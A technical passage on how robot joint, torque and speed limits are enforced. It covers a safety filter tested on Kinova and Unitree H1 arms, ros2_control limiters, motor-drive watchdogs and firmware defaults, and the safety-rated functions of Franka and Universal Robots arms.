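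Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, with a publicly available policy not trained to respect limits. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1 kHz. In normal use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's own safety shutdown. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

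The second robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid, with the policy at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz. This policy's training had discouraged it from breaking position and torque limits. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques would cause. In runs of about a minute each, they counted these violations per second on the real robot:

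| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The main result is a 92% reduction in violations, from 10.04 to 0.80. Nearly all of the reduction comes from torque violations, which a plain clip would also have removed. Joint speed is harder to limit because the filter must predict how the robot will respond. Speed violations fell by a quarter with one version of the filter and rose with the other.

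A simulation gives better evidence that the filter does more than a torque clip. Muraccioli and colleagues ran 200 trials with aggressive walking commands and ended each trial at a fall, a serious violation or 60 seconds. Under the policy alone, the robot broke joint limits in 84% of trials and collided with itself in the other 16%, and clipping the torques didn't change this. The filter eliminated both kinds of violation, but the robot fell in every trial. Median survival rose from 2.59 s to about 3 s. Part of that gain comes from the stopping rule, since the robot lasted about as long without the filter when violations didn't end the trial.

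Sometimes no acceleration satisfies every constraint. On uneven ground in simulation, the rate was about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The program then either damps all the joints or sends the policy's torques after only clipping them. The second option does not enforce the position, speed and collision limits when they conflict, although survival times did not differ significantly between the two options.

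On the H1, the whole calculation took an average of 0.35 ms of each 2.5 ms cycle. That average leaves a comfortable margin, but a real-time guarantee depends on the slowest cycle.

The H1 accepts target angles rather than torques, so the filter computes the target angle that makes the robot's own spring-and-damper law produce the intended torque. The torque is exact only while the joint's angle and speed stay the same as in the calculation. With a stiffness of 200 Nm per radian, the spring torque on a joint turning at 5 rad/s changes by 2.5 Nm before the next message.

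### Joint limits in ros2_control

Engineers who don't want to write their own controller can use ros2_control, the control framework in the widely used open-source robot software ROS 2. For years, its joint limits offered less protection than users might assume. AndyZe (2022) explained on the ROS question site that the standard controller for following trajectories did not enforce joint limits. The motion planner, MoveIt, respected them, so a policy that sent commands without going through the planner bypassed the limits.

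The ros2_control framework has included limit enforcement since version 4.28.0, released in April 2025, according to the ROS changelog. The software reads limits from a configuration file or from the file that describes the robot's links and joints, according to ros2_control's *joint_limits Namespace Reference*. One limiter clips position, velocity and acceleration to their permitted ranges. Another uses a separate set of soft limits from the robot's description file.

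A week after the first release, version 4.28.1 changed the position limiter to work from the previous command, whereas LeRobot's clip works from the measured position. If something blocks the joint, a limit of 1° from the previous target lets a policy move the target another 1° away from the joint every cycle, and the motor pushes harder each time. Keeping each target within 1° of the measured position prevents the gap from growing beyond that. However, when the limiter works from the previous command, a noisy or outdated sensor reading does not shift the permitted range.

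Users can switch the limits off, as ros2_control's *joint limiting* guide explains. The parameter `enforce_command_limits` covers all the hardware, while `<limits enable="false"/>` in the description file can disable the limits for one joint or for a single type of command to that joint. Limits in the description file may therefore not be in force, but the software prints active limits at startup, so an engineer can check. The limiter can also fail, and version 4.34.0 fixed a bug in July 2025 that crashed it when a joint used several types of command.

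### What the controller still shares with the policy

Enforcing a limit in a separate process protects it from bugs and crashes in the policy's code, but the limit and the policy may still depend on the same model of the robot. The official description of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's mass. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected it by hand, though not perfectly, and used the corrected model both to train the policy and to run the filter. Any remaining error can make the policy's commands worse and the filter's corrections wrong at the same time, which is a common-cause failure.

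The filter partly compensates by estimating the torques missing from the model, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues showed that if model error changes a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint's speed can exceed its limit by up to δ/λ. With λ = 20 per second and δ = 10 rad/s², the excess can reach 0.5 rad/s. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, the filter allowed no violations, which suggests that model error caused many of the violations on the real robot.

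A limit check can also depend on the same sensors as the controller. On TriFinger, the same joint angles go to the policy, the position controller and the angle check. If a sensor slips by 10°, the joint can go 10° past its real limit and still pass the check. The H1 has no force sensors, so the filter estimates the load on each foot from the knee torque. That estimate depends on the body's speed, and the estimate of the body's speed depends on the load on the feet.

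The controller's commands also have to reach the motors over a network. On the H1, rates above 400 Hz caused delays in Unitree's interface, so a faster filter would not have made the robot respond faster. Delays make the controller act on old measurements and make its corrections arrive late.

The policy and the controller often run on one computer. TriFinger uses an ordinary PC running a real-time version of Ubuntu. This system can give the controller priority when a neural network is using most of the processor, but a power failure or an operating system crash stops both programs. Of TriFinger's five checks, only the time-out on the motor board still works after that.

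## Limits in motor firmware and watchdogs

The firmware in a motor drive keeps running when the control computer crashes, so it can still enforce a limit. It also keeps carrying out the computer's last command. Barrett's *WAM Arm User's Manual* states that the WAM's drives hold the last commanded torque until a new command arrives or they switch to idle.

The harm from a held torque depends on what the torque was for. On a stationary arm, a torque that only balances gravity does little damage for a while. A torque that was speeding up a joint keeps speeding it up, and one that was braking a joint stops it and then drives it backwards. If a joint and everything it carries have an inertia of 1 kg·m², and the held torque exceeds gravity and friction by 10 Nm, then a joint starting from rest turns less than 0.1° in 16 ms and reaches 0.16 rad/s. It has turned 3° and reached 1 rad/s after 100 ms,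 and 72° and 5 rad/s after half a second.

A control program is easy to stall. The program for Barrett's WAM arm sends new torques every 2 ms and runs on a real-time extension of Linux. Its control thread loses priority if it prints text to the screen, writes to a file or allocates memory, so a single debugging message can lead to a stall. When the program resumes after a short stall, it corrects the arm's drift with large torques, which a person holding the arm feels as a slight jerk. Under some conditions the arm can become unstable.

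### The watchdog cycle

A watchdog in the firmware limits how long a drive acts on an old message. Its cycle has four steps:

1. A message arrives. The drive acts on it and starts a timer.
2. If another message arrives in time, the timer restarts.
3. If the timer runs out, the drive abandons the last command and carries out a preset reaction.
4. The drive ignores further commands until it receives an explicit reset.

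Without the last step, the arm would start moving again without warning when a stalled program recovers. mjbots' *moteus reports mode 11* explains that the moteus, an open-source controller for brushless motors, leaves its timeout state only after a stop command. A copy of the moteus release notes hosted by Safety CLI records a bug in this step. When the developers added speed and acceleration limits, some commands could again produce torque after a timeout. A later version fixed the bug.

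The timeout has to be longer than the normal gap between messages, with some allowance for lost ones. A program that commands the drives directly at 30 Hz sends a message every 33 ms, so a watchdog that tolerates one lost message must wait at least 67 ms. If a controller sends a message every 2 ms, a watchdog that waits 16 ms can tolerate seven lost messages in a row. Putting a fast controller between the policy and the drives therefore allows a much shorter timeout.

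An engineer also has to choose the reaction. mjbots' *Configuration Parameters* lists four for the moteus, and each suits a different situation.

- **Cut power.** The motor spins freely. It can't push anyone, but a raised arm falls unless friction or a mechanical brake holds it. The outer end of a uniform horizontal link with negligible friction drops nearly 0.3 m in the first 0.2 seconds.
- **Brake.** The drive connects the motor's windings to each other. A turning motor generates a voltage, which then drives a current that opposes the motion. The braking torque grows with speed and disappears at standstill, so a raised arm sinks slowly and a trapped person can push it away slowly.
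- **Damp.** The drive actively opposes motion, up to a torque that the user sets. A raised arm may still sink. Unlike braking, damping needs a working angle sensor and power for the motor.
- **Hold position.** The drive slows the motor to a standstill and holds it there. A raised arm stays up, but a trapped person stays trapped.

The July 2023 firmware added the option to hold position after a watchdog timeout, according to mjbots' *New "hold position" watchdog timeout mode for moteus* (2023). In this mode, only the drive's overall current limit caps the torque. The drive slows the motor at its default acceleration limit, or tries to stop it immediately if the user hasn't set one. Engineers who use this mode therefore need to set both limits with an unexpected stop in mind.

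A drive can also react one way to stop the motor and another way once it has stopped. When messages stop arriving, IQ Motion's motor modules can coast, drive the motor at 0 V or start moving to a stowed position. After the motor stops, the module can play a tune through it, and then it coasts, brakes or follows its stow settings.

### The Safety Module on the WAM

On the WAM, the separate computer in the base also acts as a watchdog. Barrett calls it the Safety Module and uses the same type of board for it as for the motor drives. It listens to the CAN bus, the data line that the control computer and the drives share, and shuts the arm down if a value passes a fault threshold. Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions* gives these defaults:

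| Quantity | Warning | Fault | Reaction to fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of elbow or end of arm | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | Idle |
| Commanded motor torque | 4,731 units (4.6 A) | 5,204 units (5.1 A) | Idle |
| Low supply voltage | 22 V | 19 V | Idle |
| High supply voltage | 54 V | 57 V | Emergency stop |
| Silence from the computer or a drive | – | 16 ms | Emergency stop |

Each drive clips torque commands to its own maximum, which the standard software sets to 4,731 units. Barrett chose this default to stay within the breaking strength of the arm's steel cables. The module reads the command before it is clipped. On a command for 5,000 units, the drive applies 4,731 and the module turns on a warning light, while a command for 6,000 makes the module idle the whole arm. The module's fault threshold is 10% above its warning level, so it catches commands that the drives should never receive in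 normal use.

Outside forces, including gravity, can move the WAM's joints and turn the motors into generators, which raises the voltage. The module diverts the excess above 54 V. If the voltage still reaches 57 V, the module stops the arm before the power supply reaches its own cut-off at about 60 V.

The speed check can underestimate the speed of the tool. The module calculates the speed of the elbow and of a point 350 mm beyond it, and ignores movement of the wrist. If only the elbow joint turns and the tip of a tool is 600 mm from the elbow, the tip is moving at 1.7 m/s when the checked point reaches 1 m/s.

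#### Why the module has two ways to stop

Excessive speed or torque normally triggers what Barrett calls a soft fault, and the arm goes idle. The drives stay powered but ignore torque commands, and they brake the motors by connecting the windings together. They also keep tracking the motor angles, so an operator can reset the fault and continue.

A loss of communication triggers a hard fault, in which the module removes the voltage from the motors' supply line and connects that line to ground. This brakes the motors without relying on the drives. The drives lose their record of the angles, so someone has to move the arm to its home position by hand and restart the program.

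Barrett makes this distinction because idle braking depends on working drives. If a program commands too much torque while every drive is working, the drives can still brake safely. But a drive that stops communicating may have crashed, so it can't be relied on to brake. On the WAM, according to the manual, a firmware reset leaves the drive's motor spinning freely, with no torque or braking. The module reacts the same way when the control computer stops communicating, even though the drives may be working.

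The module also escalates a soft fault to a hard one, triggering an emergency stop, if the arm is still above the speed limit half a second after going idle. An arm that continues at 1 m/s travels half a metre in that time, so this is a slow backup for failed braking. Both kinds of braking resist motion without locking the joints, because a locked arm could trap a person.

#### What the module shares with the control program

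The module has its own processor, so it still works when the control computer crashes. However, it calculates speed from the angles that the drives report. If a drive keeps sending messages on time but reports a constant angle while the joint moves, neither the module's check for missing messages nor its speed check will detect the fault.

The control program can also temporarily switch off the module's checks. At startup, the program tells each drive its initial angle, and the sudden change in the reported angle looks like an enormous speed. To prevent a false stop, the program first sets the module's `IFAULT` counter. While the counter is above zero, the module ignores each fault and reduces the counter by one. Barrett gives 0 to 20 as the counter's typical range. A bug that sets it to 20 during normal operation would make the module ignore the next 20 faults.

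The program can change the thresholds over the same bus. The torque and speed thresholds return to their defaults when the arm powers up, so a careless change lasts only until someone switches the arm off. Voltage thresholds can persist in the module's permanent memory. The module stores speed limits in a format that overflows at 8 m/s, so a very high limit becomes negative.

### Default settings on two common drives

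Many low-cost research arms have no separate safety board and depend on the settings of each drive. Two common types differ a lot in what they restrict by default. The XM430-W350 is a Dynamixel servo, which combines a small motor, gears, an angle sensor and a drive in one case. The moteus is a bare controller board that attaches to a motor. The defaults below come from ROBOTIS's *XM430-W350* and from mjbots' manuals, including *Configuration*.

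| Limit | Dynamixel XM430-W350 | moteus |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Off; adjustable from 20 ms to 2.54 s | On for commands from scripts, off for typed diagnostic commands |
| Current | 3.2 A, but inactive in the default mode | Factory maximum, active in normal control |
| Position | One full turn | User sets a range for the application |
| Speed | No cap on moves to a position | Default speed and acceleration limits unset on bare boards |
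| Temperature | Motor off above 80 °C | Less torque above one temperature, none above a higher one |

#### Dynamixel

The servo's default current limit has no effect at the recommended 12 V. The limit is 3.2 A (1,193 units of 2.69 mA), but the motor draws only 2.3 A when completely blocked. It then produces 4.1 Nm, or a push of 41 N at 10 cm from the axis. The default speed limit of 45.8 revolutions per minute is barely below the motor's unloaded speed of 46, and it applies only to speed commands. A separate setting controls speed for moves to a position, and its default of zero means no limit.

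To cap the torque at about 1 Nm, an engineer could divide that figure by the 1.78 Nm per ampere that ROBOTIS gives for a blocked motor at 12 V, which yields 0.56 A, or a setting of 208. The cap is only approximate because friction in the gears, which reduce the motor's speed by a factor of 353.5, makes current an imprecise measure of torque.

The setting also has no effect until the engineer changes the servo's mode. The default position mode enforces position limits but not the current limit, while current-based position control enforces the current limit but ignores the position limits. Because the servo can't enforce both at once, an engineer who needs both has to put one of them in a higher layer, such as the policy wrapper. ROBOTIS's *2XL430-W250*, which covers another servo, lists no current limit in its table of saved limits, but it does list a limit on the drive's output voltage,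 which reduces torque and speed together.

The XM430's watchdog is off until a program turns it on, and the setting returns to zero (off) whenever the servo loses power, unless the user has configured the servo to restore its settings. For a 30 Hz program that must tolerate one lost message, the shortest suitable value is 4, or 80 ms. After a timeout, the servo stops and rejects new targets until a program writes zero to the watchdog setting. Writing zero also turns the watchdog off, so a recovery routine that doesn't write the timeout again leaves the servo without a watchdog for the rest of the session.

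By default, the firmware shuts the motor off in response to overheating, prolonged overload, electrical shock or insufficient power. It can also do so when the angle sensor malfunctions, but only if the user enables that option. A shutdown removes all torque until the servo reboots, so an overheated arm may drop its load. The WAM's drives instead lower their maximum torque gradually over the last 16 °C before their limit of 82 °C. As its board heats up, the moteus also reduces torque first and shuts off only at a higher temperature. A loaded arm may then sag before it falls, which gives an operator some warning. On the moteus, protection based on the motor's own temperature needs an extra sensor, which the user has to connect and enable.

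#### moteus

The moteus drive applies its current limit to every command, as long as it uses its normal control method. If a joint passes its position limit, the drive applies no torque that would push it further out, and it will not start if the joint is already outside the limit. Without a speed or acceleration limit, the drive moves to each new position as fast as the controller's settings and the torque limits allow.

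Another option caps the gap between the commanded and measured positions. AthenaZero needs this kind of check because its drives add a spring torque to the torque that the host has already limited. With a stiffness of 50 Nm per revolution and a maximum gap of 0.02 revolutions, for example, the spring adds at most 1 Nm.

Industrial controllers also monitor this gap, but some treat a large one as a fault. The Power PMAC, for example, disables a motor if the gap passes a set limit, according to Delta Tau's *Power PMAC User's Manual* (2011). By default, it also brings the other motors in the group to a controlled stop. Its software position limits are off by default.

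### Changing limits over the same bus

A setting in firmware stays in force if the control computer crashes, but the computer can usually change it. The Dynamixel keeps its current, position and temperature limits in permanent memory, which the firmware locks whenever the motor is on. A program has to turn the motor off before changing these limits, so a stray message during a movement can't change them. The lock doesn't cover the watchdog, the speed of position moves or the controller's gains.

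On the moteus, changes to any setting take effect immediately, though they disappear at the next power-up unless the user saves them. Individual commands can also override several limits. mjbots' *Register Reference* lists fields in a command that

- set a different timeout or remove it;
- ignore the position limits;
- replace or remove the default speed and acceleration limits;
- switch temporarily to a mode that applies a fixed voltage.

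The fixed-voltage mode doesn't use the angle or current sensors for control. It disables the current, torque and position limits and the gradual reduction of torque with temperature, leaving only the shutdown for overheating.

NaN has a specific meaning in several of these fields. In the position field, it means the motor's current position, so a NaN from the policy holds the joint still if the commanded speed is zero. In the timeout field, it disables the watchdog for that command. In the drive's settings, a NaN position limit means no limit. Omitting the position from a command can be riskier than sending NaN, because the drive uses zero instead and moves the joint there.

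These overrides are useful for testing, but they make the drive's limits depend on the program that commands it. An engineer can reduce the risk by putting the code that communicates with the drives in a separate process, as on TriFinger, and giving the policy no access to these fields.

### What firmware can't detect

A drive measures only its own motor and electronics, and an arm can draw the same current when lifting a box as when pressing on a person's hand. Firmware also can't detect whether a joint angle that is safe over an empty table would drive the gripper into a cup. Makers therefore choose default limits that protect the motor, electronics or cables, and an engineer has to work out separately whether those limits protect a person.

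Even a drive's measurements of its own motor can fail. Delta Tau warns that if the signal from an angle sensor disappears, the controller may read a constant position and keep increasing its output to correct an error that never shrinks. Limits on current, position and the gap between target and measurement may then react too late or not at all. Many Power PMAC interfaces have a circuit that checks for the sensor's signal directly.

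A watchdog can't detect wrong commands either, because each message restarts the timer, even one with a target position inside a tabletop. A program can also restart the timer without sending new targets. On the Dynamixel, any instruction restarts it, so a logging routine that regularly reads the temperature can keep the watchdog from triggering after the control routine has hung. mjbots advises users to resend the same command while a program waits. If a separate thread does this, it may keep resending the command after the policy has crashed.

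The Power PMAC's own watchdog checks that both a fast routine and a slower background program are still running. The fast routine reduces a counter by one each time it runs, and the changing counter produces a signal for a hardware timer. The background program resets the counter at the end of each cycle. If the background program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the controller disables all the motors. If the fast routine hangs, the background program detects that the counter has stopped changing and disables them. If both hang, the hardware timer shuts down the processor and opens a relay, which an engineer can wire to cut off other equipment.

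The counter's starting value determines how quickly the watchdog detects a hang. The Power PMAC starts from 5,000 unless the user sets a value of at least 100. At 1,000 counts a second, the counter would take five seconds to run out from 5,000.

An engineer can connect a policy to the drives in a similar way. Each new output from a 50 Hz policy sets a counter to 60, and a 1 kHz controller reduces it by one every cycle. If the policy hangs, the counter reaches zero after 60 ms and the controller stops the arm. If the controller hangs as well, the drives receive no messages and their own watchdogs trip. Because only new outputs reset the counter, it detects that the policy has stopped even if a logging routine or resending thread is still running. It does not detect a policy that keeps producing wrong targets on time.

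## What commercial arms enforce themselves

On a commercial arm, the manufacturer's software sits between the user's controller and the motor drives, and it can reject a wrong target even if the target arrives on time. Part of that software aborts a motion when a command or a measurement leaves its permitted range. These checks protect the arm and help researchers find mistakes, but their behavior when a component fails is not certified. A safety-rated function, by contrast, is a limit or stop that the manufacturer has built and certified to a stated reliability under a functional-safety standard.

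The Franka Research 3 checks commands in great detail but has only a few safety-rated limits, none of them on force. Universal Robots arms have safety-rated limits on force, momentum, power and several other quantities.

### How the Franka arm checks commands

A user's program drives the Franka arm through the Franka Control Interface (FCI), a network connection that carries one command every millisecond. The commands go to Control, the computer unit that comes with the arm. A command can specify joint torques, or the position or velocity of the joints or the tool.

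Franka Robotics divides its requirements into recommended and necessary conditions. The robot adjusts the trajectory and continues if a command breaks a recommended condition, but aborts the motion immediately if it breaks a necessary one. For joint positions and velocities, the necessary conditions are the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk.

Control calculates these quantities from successive commands. If q_k is the commanded angle in cycle k and Δt is 0.001 s, then

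speed: v_k = (q_k − q_(k−1))/Δt

acceleration: a_k = (v_k − v_(k−1))/Δt

jerk: j_k = (a_k − a_(k−1))/Δt

A policy that sent its raw targets to Control would fail this check almost at once. If joint 1 is at rest and the next target is 1° (0.0175 rad) away, the calculated speed is 17.5 rad/s, more than six times the limit of 2.62 rad/s. The jerk limit of 5,000 rad/s³ allows the acceleration to rise by only 5 rad/s² per cycle, so the largest permitted first step from rest is about 0.0003°. A real-time controller therefore has to turn the policy's targets into a smooth path. Once smoothed, even a wrong target passes Control's checks, as long as it lies within the joint's range.

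The speed limit shrinks as a joint approaches the end of its range. For a joint moving towards its upper position limit q_max, the highest permitted speed is

v_max(q) = −v_off + √(2·a_dec·(q_max − q))

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the joint's ordinary speed limit. The square root is the speed from which a joint braking at a_dec would come to rest exactly at q_max, and the offset v_off adds a margin. For joint 1, q_max is 2.9007 rad, a_dec is 6 rad/s² and v_off is 0.6599 rad/s.

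| Distance from position limit | Highest speed towards it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 rad or more | 2.62 rad/s |
| 0.5 rad | 1.79 rad/s |
| 0.2 rad | 0.89 rad/s |
| 0.1 rad | 0.44 rad/s |
| 0.036 rad or less | 0 |

With 0.2 rad remaining, for example, the square root is 1.55 rad/s, and subtracting the offset leaves 0.89 rad/s. A joint moving at that speed and decelerating at 6 rad/s² needs 0.066 rad to stop, so two thirds of the remaining distance is margin.

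A policy wrapper that checks only for 2.62 rad/s would accept commands that make the robot abort. A program can instead use Franka's library to get the velocity limits for the joint's current position. Franka Robotics also suggests simpler fixed limits, such as 2 rad/s within ±2.35 rad for joint 1. That is slightly too high at the edge of the range, where the formula allows only 1.92 rad/s. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested on the Kinova arm also slows a joint before its position limit, but by correcting the command, so the task can continue.

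Under torque control, the only necessary condition on the command is that the torque changes by no more than 1,000 Nm per second. A policy can meet that condition while driving the arm into a table. Control therefore relies on measurements, and stops the arm if a joint passes its position limit or if a joint or the tool moves too fast. These conditions are among the 41 error flags in ROS's *Struct Errors*, which also include excessive power, instability and an imminent self-collision. Despite the self-collision check, an arm moving at full speed under torque control may still hit itself.

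### The rate limiter in the user's library

Franka Robotics' *libfranka* describes the library that handles the user's end of the connection. The library has its own rate limiter, which alters commands before they leave the user's computer. It caps the rate of change of torque commands and the acceleration and jerk of motion commands. The limiter has been on by default since version 0.4.0, but a program can switch it off with one argument when it starts the control loop. Switching it off does not affect the checks in Control.

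If a controller requests a jump from 0 to 20 Nm in one cycle, the limiter, when on, spreads the increase over 20 ms. Without it, the jump reaches Control, which aborts the motion and reports a torque discontinuity.

The limiter is meant to help a well-designed controller cope with an imperfect network. Franka Robotics strongly recommends turning it off for the first tests of a new control loop, because limiting a signal that isn't smooth can make the arm unstable. The limiter can also hide a mistake, since the experimenter sees a sluggish arm instead of an error message. A low-pass filter, also on by default, smooths the commands but does not keep them within the limits.

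When a program commands the pose of the tool, the limiter also does not check the joint limits after Control converts the pose into joint angles. In some poses, a slow movement of the tool requires a very fast movement of a joint, so Control may still abort the motion.

### Lost packets

The user's program has less than about 0.3 ms of each cycle to calculate. If a command doesn't arrive in time, Control extrapolates by assuming constant acceleration or, under torque control, constant torque. After 20 missing commands in a row, or 20 ms, it stops the control loop. A joint that was turning at 1 rad/s and accelerating at 10 rad/s² moves another 1.3° in those 20 ms and speeds up to 1.2 rad/s.

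Shorter gaps can also stop the arm, because the commands that follow may not match the path Control has extrapolated. Suppose a joint is moving at constant speed and the program starts to brake it at 10 rad/s², but the next five commands go missing. Control extrapolates the joint's position at constant speed, so the sixth command lies 0.00018 rad behind the extrapolated path. Control treats this difference as a change within one cycle and calculates a deceleration of about 180 rad/s², eighteen times the limit. The motion aborts, even though the program never commanded a deceleration above the limit. The rate limiter in the library can prevent these aborts.

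The check for missing commands can't detect a hung policy if the user's 1 kHz program keeps sending the last target, and neither can a drive's watchdog.

### Reflexes

The Franka arm has torque sensors in all seven joints. Control uses a model of the arm to estimate how much of the measured torque comes from outside forces and triggers a reflex if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The user's program sets the thresholds. An example program in Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) uses 20 Nm for the first joint, falling to 12 Nm for the last, and 20 N for the force at the tool in each direction.

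In that example, joints 5 and 6 have thresholds of 16 and 14 Nm, although Franka lists a maximum torque of 12 Nm for both. If one of these joints pushes slowly against an object, it probably can't reach its own threshold, and the reflex then depends on the force estimate at the tool.

That estimate depends on the load parameters the program has set in Control. Suppose the gripper picks up a 1 kg object and nobody has entered its mass. The estimate then includes the object's weight as an outside force of about 10 N pulling the tool down. If the arm presses down on a person's hand, the hand pushes up, and the first 10 N of that push cancels the apparent pull. The contact force has to reach 30 N before the estimate reaches the 20 N threshold.

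The estimates are also less accurate when the arm accelerates hard, so low thresholds cause false stops. Contact tasks need higher thresholds, because gripping an object or pushing on a surface would otherwise trigger the reflex.

A program can clear a reflex with the function `automaticErrorRecovery` and continue without human help. This is convenient in unattended training, but a script that clears every error and retries can make the arm press on the same object repeatedly.

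Franka Robotics warns that the reflexes and related monitoring do not conform to any safety standard and do not guarantee safety. The program that runs the policy can raise the thresholds, enter a wrong load or clear the errors, so the reflexes are not independent of it.

### What a safety rating promises

Franka Robotics and Universal Robots both rate their safety functions under ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. Its Performance Levels run from PL a, the least reliable, to PL e (Texas Instruments, 2022). The standard also sorts architectures into categories by their resistance to faults, from B, the weakest, to 4.

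Most of the functions on both makers' arms are rated PL d, Category 3. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes PL d as the second-highest level and Category 3 as an architecture in which no single fault can disable the function. Texas Instruments adds that after detecting a fault, the system must keep the robot in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. Designers usually meet this requirement with two channels, such as two processors that check each other and can each stop the motors. Two channels do not protect against a common-cause failure, such as an engineer entering a wrong limit for both.

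Manufacturers also state a probability of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the figure is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its functions. A year has 8,760 hours, so for an arm that runs continuously the bound is

1.8 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ≈ 0.0016 per year

This equals one dangerous failure of a given function in about 630 years, or up to 1.6 such failures a year in a fleet of 1,000 arms. A failure can injure someone only if it coincides with a situation in which the function is needed.

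When a function depends on outside equipment, the failure probabilities add. If an engineer connects a laser scanner with a failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to the arm's stop input, and the arm's own bound is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, the bound for the combined function is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

A low failure rate isn't enough for a high Performance Level (PL). Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) lists failure rates of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the arm's PL d functions and 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ for the function that cuts power to the gripper. Despite its similar failure rate, the gripper function is only PL b, with a Category B architecture in which a single fault can disable the function.

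### Three ways to stop

The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which have nothing to do with the architecture categories in ISO 13849-1.

- **Stop category 0** removes power from the motors immediately. On the Franka arm, the brakes engage at the same time. Many drives do this with a Safe Torque Off circuit, which prevents the drive from producing torque whatever its software commands.
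- **Stop category 1** uses the motors to slow the arm to a standstill and then removes the power.
- **Stop category 2** also slows the arm with the motors but leaves the power on, so the arm holds its position and can resume quickly.

Category 1 and 2 stops need working drives, so the Franka arm monitors whether it is slowing down as it should. Barrett's Safety Module cuts the motor supply when a drive stops communicating, because a category 0 stop doesn't need the drives to brake.

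An emergency stop may only be category 0 or 1, and both manufacturers use category 1. Universal Robots provides a category 2 safeguard stop for routine interruptions, such as a person stepping through a light curtain. The term for this in ISO's robot standard is "protective stop", but Universal Robots uses that term for stops that are not safety-related. So the forum user whose program passed three checks and still caused a protective stop may not have triggered a safety function.

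### Safety-rated functions on the Franka arm

The Franka arm's PL d functions include the emergency stop, the enabling devices (buttons that a person must hold halfway down to permit motion) and two configurable inputs. Six more functions monitor the arm itself:

| Function | What it monitors | Can users set a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian position | Whether parts of the arm are inside or outside a box | Yes |
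| Cartesian speed | Speed of parts of the arm | Yes |
| Standstill | Whether parts of the arm stay still | No |
| Joint position | Each joint's range | No |
| Joint speed | Speed of a single joint, for instance during recovery from an error | No |
| Joint distance | Movement of a single joint, for instance while its brake opens | No |

The Cartesian functions and the standstill function check the flange, elbow and wrist, and up to five spheres that the user defines to model the tool. None of the functions limits force or torque. Franka Robotics states that everything outside its list of safety functions has no safety rating and that users are not allowed to rely on it. This includes the reflexes, the necessary conditions on commands and the speed limit that decreases near the end of a joint's range.

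A user with the safety operator role sets the limits in the Watchman tool. Each rule combines a safety function, optional conditions and a reaction, such as a category 1 stop. The safety operator must test any changes before activating them and must allow for stopping distance. If the arm needs 150 mm to stop from its working speed, the boundary must be at least 150 mm in front of whatever it protects.

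In the June 2026 manual for system version 5.10, Franka Robotics warns that the FCI cannot control the arm while a rule on Cartesian position or speed is in place, but only on earlier versions. A laboratory with an older version has to remove those rules before its own controller or policy can move the arm.

The warning does not mention the emergency stop, the enabling devices or joint position monitoring, so these remain available under external control on older versions, but they don't cap the arm's speed. Franka describes the joint-speed function as an internal protection for situations such as recovery, and an engineer should not rely on it during an experiment.

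Even with version 5.10, the system responds to a violation by switching to a recovery setup in which the violated rule is inactive, so that someone can move the arm back. Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* also cautions that research use, and the FCI in particular, may deviate from the product manual, which Franka wrote for its production arm.

### Universal Robots' safety functions

Universal Robots offers a longer list of adjustable limits, all at PL d, Category 3. The figures below come from the simplified table in its manual. The company's support page, *e-Series and UR-Series Safety Functions*, links to a fuller document dated November 2025.

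| Limit | How the arm stays within it | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | Slows down or stops | 1.15° per second |
| Position and angle of tool | Slows down, reduces torque or stops | 40 mm, 3° |
| Speed of tool and elbow | Stops if necessary | 50 mm/s |
| Force at tool and elbow | Caps joint torques, then stops | 25 N |
| Momentum | Stops if necessary | 3 kg·m/s |
| Power | Reduces torque but maintains speed | 10 W |
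| Stopping time | Slows down or stops | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | Slows down or stops | 40 mm |

A tolerance matters most when the limit is small. If the tolerance is 25 N, a cautious engineer who sets a force limit of 100 N would allow for 125 N in the risk assessment. For a limit of 50 N, the same tolerance is half the limit.

The Franka arm aborts a motion when a command would exceed a limit, whereas Universal Robots' safety functions often let the motion continue at a lower speed. They also do part of the calculation that Franka leaves to the safety operator. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* explains that the limits on joint position, tool position and tool angle account for the distance the arm needs to stop. The arm slows down before it reaches a boundary, so the engineer can place the boundary closer to the protected area.

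Unlike the limits on stopping, the power limit applies to the sum over all joints of torque multiplied by angular speed, and the arm stays within it by reducing torque rather than speed. The arm may therefore lack the torque to follow a policy that commands a fast motion with a heavy load.

Each joint also has a torque limit that the factory sets and users cannot change. Exceeding it triggers a category 0 stop.

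An engineer can prepare a second, stricter set of settings for when a person is nearby. The arm switches to them near a chosen plane or when an external device, such as a laser scanner, triggers an input. Universal Robots allows the arm up to 500 ms after an external trigger to reach the stricter settings. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the scanner has to detect people at least 0.8 m before they come within reach.

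### How the force limit divides the work

Universal Robots' force limit continually recalculates how much torque each joint may produce, because the force from a given torque depends on where contact happens.

For example, a single shoulder joint might have a force limit of 100 N, with the tool 0.8 m from its axis and the elbow 0.4 m from it. If we ignore gravity, a contact force of 100 N corresponds to a joint torque of 80 Nm at the tool and 40 Nm at the elbow. The limit has to hold at both points, so the joint may produce at most 40 Nm.

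Several parts of the system then enforce the limit:

1. Each joint keeps its own torque within the calculated range.
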